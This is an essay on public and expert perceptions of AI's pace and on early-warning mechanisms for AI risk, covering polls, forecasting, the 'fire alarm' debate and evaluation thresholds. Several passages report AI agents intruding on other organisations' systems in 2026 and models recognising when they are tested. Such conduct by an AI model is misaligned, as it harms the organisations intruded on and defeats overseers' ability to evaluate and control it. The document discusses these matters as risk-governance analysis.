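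Much of the range in poll results comes from the wording. CBS and Quinnipiac ran polls within about a week of each other that asked about slowing down AI, and their results differ by 22 points, far more than their margins of error can explain. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slowing down so that the systems' safety could be evaluated first. With that reason given, 30% wanted companies to stop altogether, compared with 12% in the CBS poll.

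The September and October polls followed several incidents in which AI agents intruded on other organisations' systems, and a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to moderate the pace of development. But Fox News had already found a majority in January, before those incidents and Claude Mythos Preview. The polls' questions differ too much to measure how much opinion changed in between, but the January result shows that the unease didn't begin with the events of the summer.

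*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that people under 30 were more concerned about AI's pace than people over 60.

### Worried about the speed, unsure of the speed

People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without knowing how fast it is moving. They are comparing its pace with the pace they would like, and someone who dislikes AI or fears for their job may find any progress too fast. The polls are therefore good evidence that people are worried, but they reveal almost nothing about whether people know how quickly AI is progressing.

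The public does badly when surveys test its knowledge of AI. Only 24% of the participants in Battiston and colleagues' experiment knew that language models work by prediction, even though a correct answer could earn them money. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have produced 33%, so many participants held a mistaken belief, such as that the models follow a fixed set of rules.

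Estimates of when AI will reach human level are just as unsteady. The American survey found a median of two years, while in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) many Swedes put AI that can do all jobs as well as people more than 20 years away. The countries, years and definitions differ, but a tenfold gap suggests many respondents were making up an answer on the spot. In a survey by the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025), few Americans thought that AI as good as human experts would lead quickly to superhuman AI.

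The best direct comparison with specialists comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked the public, AI experts and superforecasters about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened:

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
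|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| AI experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

The three groups nearly agree about the next eight months and then diverge by up to nine years. Exponential growth bias can't explain the public's answer. A rise from 1.5 to 3 hours by December, continued in a straight line, reaches eight hours in the spring of 2029, eight years before the public's date. Even the experts' date is later than the autumn of 2028, when a straight line through their own short-term forecast reaches eight hours.

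People may have expected progress to slow down sharply, or they may have answered the two questions without connecting them. The medians could also hide individuals whose answers were consistent. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes, so the public's forecast for the end of the year had already come true.

### How far epidemics and lakes resemble AI

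The question told the Swiss students that growth would continue at a fixed rate, so any underestimate was an error. Nobody knows that about AI, and someone who expects its progress to slow may be making a reasonable forecast. Ge and colleagues, for example, split AI capability into base and reasoning abilities that improve at separate rates, and argue that overall growth will soon pass its fastest point. Later models have exceeded their fitted curve, but expecting growth to slow is not the same as misunderstanding exponential growth.

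Exponential growth bias also applies only to quantities with natural units, such as cases of a disease or hours of work, and ability has no such unit. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function", and extrapolates to systems about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. That figure again treats a doubling of task length as a doubling of ability. A person who expects AI to improve by a similar amount each year is badly wrong about the length of tasks it can do, measured in hours, but roughly right about its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

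The epidemic result probably does carry over to the time horizon itself. A doubling time of seven months is the same as growth of about 10% a month. Over three years the horizon grows 35-fold, but a reader who adds up the monthly percentages expects less than a fivefold increase. METR usually reports doubling times, which should therefore help people who read its charts, but most of the public doesn't read them.

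The lake experiment is closer to how people learn about AI. Most AI news reports yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model beat a champion, settled a conjecture or broke into a network. If anything, the experiment understates the problem, because its participants saw 80 winters in a row, while a newspaper reader in 1997 or 2022 saw something more like the first winter without ice. That reader has even less chance of telling whether gradual progress has crossed a threshold or progress has suddenly jumped.

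The lake study measured how serious the change seemed to people, but not what they would do about it. Both AI experiments that tested messages raised worry or the demand for action more easily than support for a particular remedy. Battiston and colleagues found that all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. A politician who reads polls on the pace of AI can be fairly sure that voters are uneasy, but will learn little about which law they would back.

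## Warnings issued before the visible event

Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) argues that no event will make the dangers of advanced AI obvious in time, although people who want to leave those dangers for later often assume that one will. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley gave students a questionnaire and let smoke into the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

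In Yudkowsky's explanation, each student stays calm for fear of looking panicky and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving isn't embarrassing. He argues that AI will never have such an alarm, only signs like the smoke, whose meaning people will always be able to dispute.

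### Yudkowsky's case against waiting

A distant danger can still need early work. In a comparison Yudkowsky takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, astronomers spot an alien ship due to land in 30 years, and governments start planning at once. Anyone who prefers to wait should at least have a schedule of what to start and when.

Insiders also tend to miss breakthroughs that are close. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he helped build the first aeroplane two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. But these are selected cases. Simon and Newell expected a computer chess champion 29 years before there was one, and Deep Thought's builders were also too optimistic.

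One reader of the essay pointed out that a surprised forecaster hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. This defence works only if nothing measurable changes between rolls, so it is harder to excuse a forecast that stays at 50 years while AI benchmark scores climb.

Yudkowsky adds that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, but everyone else judges from their own knowledge. Lee Sedol made this mistake when he prepared to face AlphaGo as it had been five months earlier. Experts also judge difficulty by their current tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate can do in a week what was once the most the whole field could do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years.

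Finally, he doubts that confident talk of distant dates rests on any model of progress. He once asked a panel of famous researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely wouldn't do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered, both hesitantly. He also cites a survey in which experts expected machines to be able to do every task in 44 years but every occupation only in 121. (Another reader noted that the second group had first estimated dates for several individual jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later.)

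This last argument has weakened since 2017, because METR and Epoch AI now publish trends that anyone can extend and check. The 2025 forecasters came within a point of the actual FrontierMath score. But nobody could tell from any trend that AI would help prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

Even a clear sign might not help, because of what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure. A country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit numbers won't become competent when thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. He also predicted that any general panic would come by coincidence, perhaps after a Hollywood film, and would focus on trivial dangers. The bank meetings of April 2026 contradict that prediction, since officials were reacting to a real advance.

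### Fire alarms have to be built

In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubts that fire alarms cure it. In one rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

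Grace suggests that when alarms do work, it is often because an authority decided beforehand that people must leave. Somebody who writes an evacuation rule long before any fire doesn't look frightened. People can also commit themselves in advance by saying they will leave if the alarm goes off.

She also argues that societies have acted on other dangers without any single alarm. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few people, and a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted several countries to ban ozone-depleting chemicals.

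Yudkowsky and Grace disagree mainly about how opinion changes between the first signs of danger and the event itself. Yudkowsky expects most people to remain about as uncertain as they are now until very late. Grace expects concern to grow gradually as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment. The polls of 2026 fit Grace's view better, since most Americans now say that AI is moving too fast. Her most practical point is that people have to create fire alarms, by choosing how much smoke triggers them and teaching others what to do when they sound.

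### Who gets the warning?

Several organisations have tried to build something like this for AI:

| Warning | Who receives it | How early it comes | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | governments and the public | about once a year | nothing |
| Company thresholds | mainly the company itself | during a model's testing | whatever the company has promised |
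| Government tests | the testing body and the developer | usually after training, sometimes before release | nothing where the tests are voluntary |
| Evaluators inside companies | the company, then the public | during development | nothing, unless the company has promised to act |
| Forecasts with probabilities | anyone who reads them | months or years ahead | nothing |

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on guidance from more than 100 experts and made no policy recommendations. In February 2026, it described growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, two months before finance officials became alarmed about Claude Mythos Preview. It also said that AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If "reliably" means an 80% success rate, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was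 already six times as long in May. A yearly report can describe the direction of progress, but its numbers soon go out of date.

Company thresholds come closest to Grace's idea of committing in advance. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that developers name dangerous capabilities beforehand and say how test results will affect their decisions. In one type of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025. Anthropic's extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 showed that such frameworks can work.

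Anthropic both sets its own warning thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

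Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute don't depend on a company's own judgement, but testing in the United States is voluntary. Tests before release can also come too late. METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that the risk begins when a company's own staff start using a model. It wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities even in models they haven't released.

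Evaluators who work inside a company could notice such problems earlier. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Amodei has compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The objection about authority is the strongest, because a bank supervisor has the backing of a regulator that can give orders.

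Forecasts can be the earliest warnings. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a model's release date to predict how highly users will rate it, then uses that rating to predict agents' test scores. It makes separate forecasts for agents with basic tools and agents with improved tools, since better tools can raise a score even if the model doesn't improve.

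### How an alarm can fail to sound

Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, the 2025 California law. But Kaplan revealed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

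Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this training-compute limit alone had left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10²⁵ operations for large developers.

A lower limit helps only for a while. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold cut in the limit keeps up with progress for

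T = ln(10)/ln(g) years.

That is 25 months if g is 3 and 20 months if g is 4, Amodei's guess for the yearly fall in training costs. More efficient training also weakens proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored centres may soon be enough for dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, replies that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities need.

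OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on training loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers loss a better guide than computation, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it could also miss a dangerous model.

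Tests of dangerous abilities can fail too. A company may argue that a model is safe because it can't complete certain tasks, but this argument no longer works once models can complete them all. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on unsolved problems instead. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

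In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They saw only the company's internal report, which is a narrow basis for a review, but that report was supposed to make the case for safety.

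### The intrusions of 2026

Officials can also hear a warning and do little about it. In its 2025 *AI action plan comment* to the US government, METR listed the abilities to work autonomously on long tasks and to subvert human control among those that make AI riskier. It also advised officials to prepare for possible rules on reporting large training runs and on outside oversight of safety plans.

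In 2026, AI agents intruded on other organisations' systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September about the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to METR, the testimony also covered patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month, and several polls found that most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down.

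By then the public, Congress and the White House had heard the warning, but President Trump and the House Speaker still dismissed the case for regulation. The administration did later tell developers to hire outside safety auditors.

Anthropic, which had called for a slowdown, didn't slow down much either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. The company had taken some steps, such as admitting evaluators, and Nesov mentions a training run it postponed until January 2027. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so it has a reason to wait for others to commit.

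These events partly support the law of continued failure. The intrusions made concern about AI respectable, but they didn't produce agreement on what to do. Yudkowsky suggests that people who say they are too uncertain to act imagine that everyone shared their estimate of the danger and had already agreed on a response. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty wasn't stopping them.

### What early warnings cost

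False alarms make people less willing to respond next time. In 2022 a forum user published a post now titled *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that has put a lot of effort into AI safety.) The user soon called the post "rash and ill-conceived" and apologised, but stood by its estimates of when AI would reach roughly human level. Its main fault was having no clear goal for anyone who responded.

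How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the response. Acting is worthwhile when

p > c/h,

where p is the probability of the danger, c is the cost of responding and h is the harm that the response would prevent. If a response could prevent $10 billion of harm, an inspection costing $10 million is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. A halt costing $5 billion needs a probability above 50%. (These figures are invented.) A weak warning should therefore trigger something cheap, such as extra testing.

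People also sometimes suspect that companies' warnings are advertising, as they did with Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview. Companies could respond by publishing their evidence, but the details might help attackers or competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

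AI companies can publish some numbers that show how fast AI is developing without disclosing their methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

### A complete warning

Most of the warnings above lack a date, a threshold or an agreed response. This example has all three. The threshold and the responses are invented, but the measurements are from May 2026:

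| Part of the warning | Content |
|---|---|
| Measure | METR's time horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate |
| Starting point | 3 hours 6 minutes, for Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026 |
| Doubling time | 4.2 months |
| Threshold | 40 hours, or one working week |
| Expected date | July 2027, with a range from March 2027 to June 2028 |
| Response at 20 hours | Companies let government testers examine new models before staff use them |
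| Response at 40 hours | Companies keep agents off the open internet until outside testers approve the safeguards |
| Grounds for withdrawal | The best horizon is still below 12 hours in June 2027 |

If h is the current horizon, H the threshold and D the doubling time, the wait is

T = D × log₂(H/h).

Going from 3.1 to 40 hours takes 3.7 doublings. At 4.2 months per doubling, the rate since late 2024, that is about 15.5 months from the model's announcement. The late end of the range uses the long-run doubling time of seven months. The early end uses three months, which allows for another speedup like the 40% increase in growth that Epoch AI found in October 2024.

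The true date could still fall outside the range. The sudden bend in the OpenAI loss figures that Cotra and Denain analysed shows how far off such a calculation can be. Testers would therefore have to recalculate the date after every major model. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends reviewing such rules every three or six months and starting stricter controls automatically when a trigger is reached.

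Somebody would also have to check that the measure works at 40 hours, since METR labelled results above 16 hours on its earlier test unreliable. The responses must also be ready beforehand, because the step from 20 to 40 hours could take only three months. A law passed in May 2026 with an 18-month delay would take effect in November 2027, four months after the expected date. Companies and governments would do better to agree on the responses while the threshold is still far off, when a promise requires little of them and doesn't make them look frightened.
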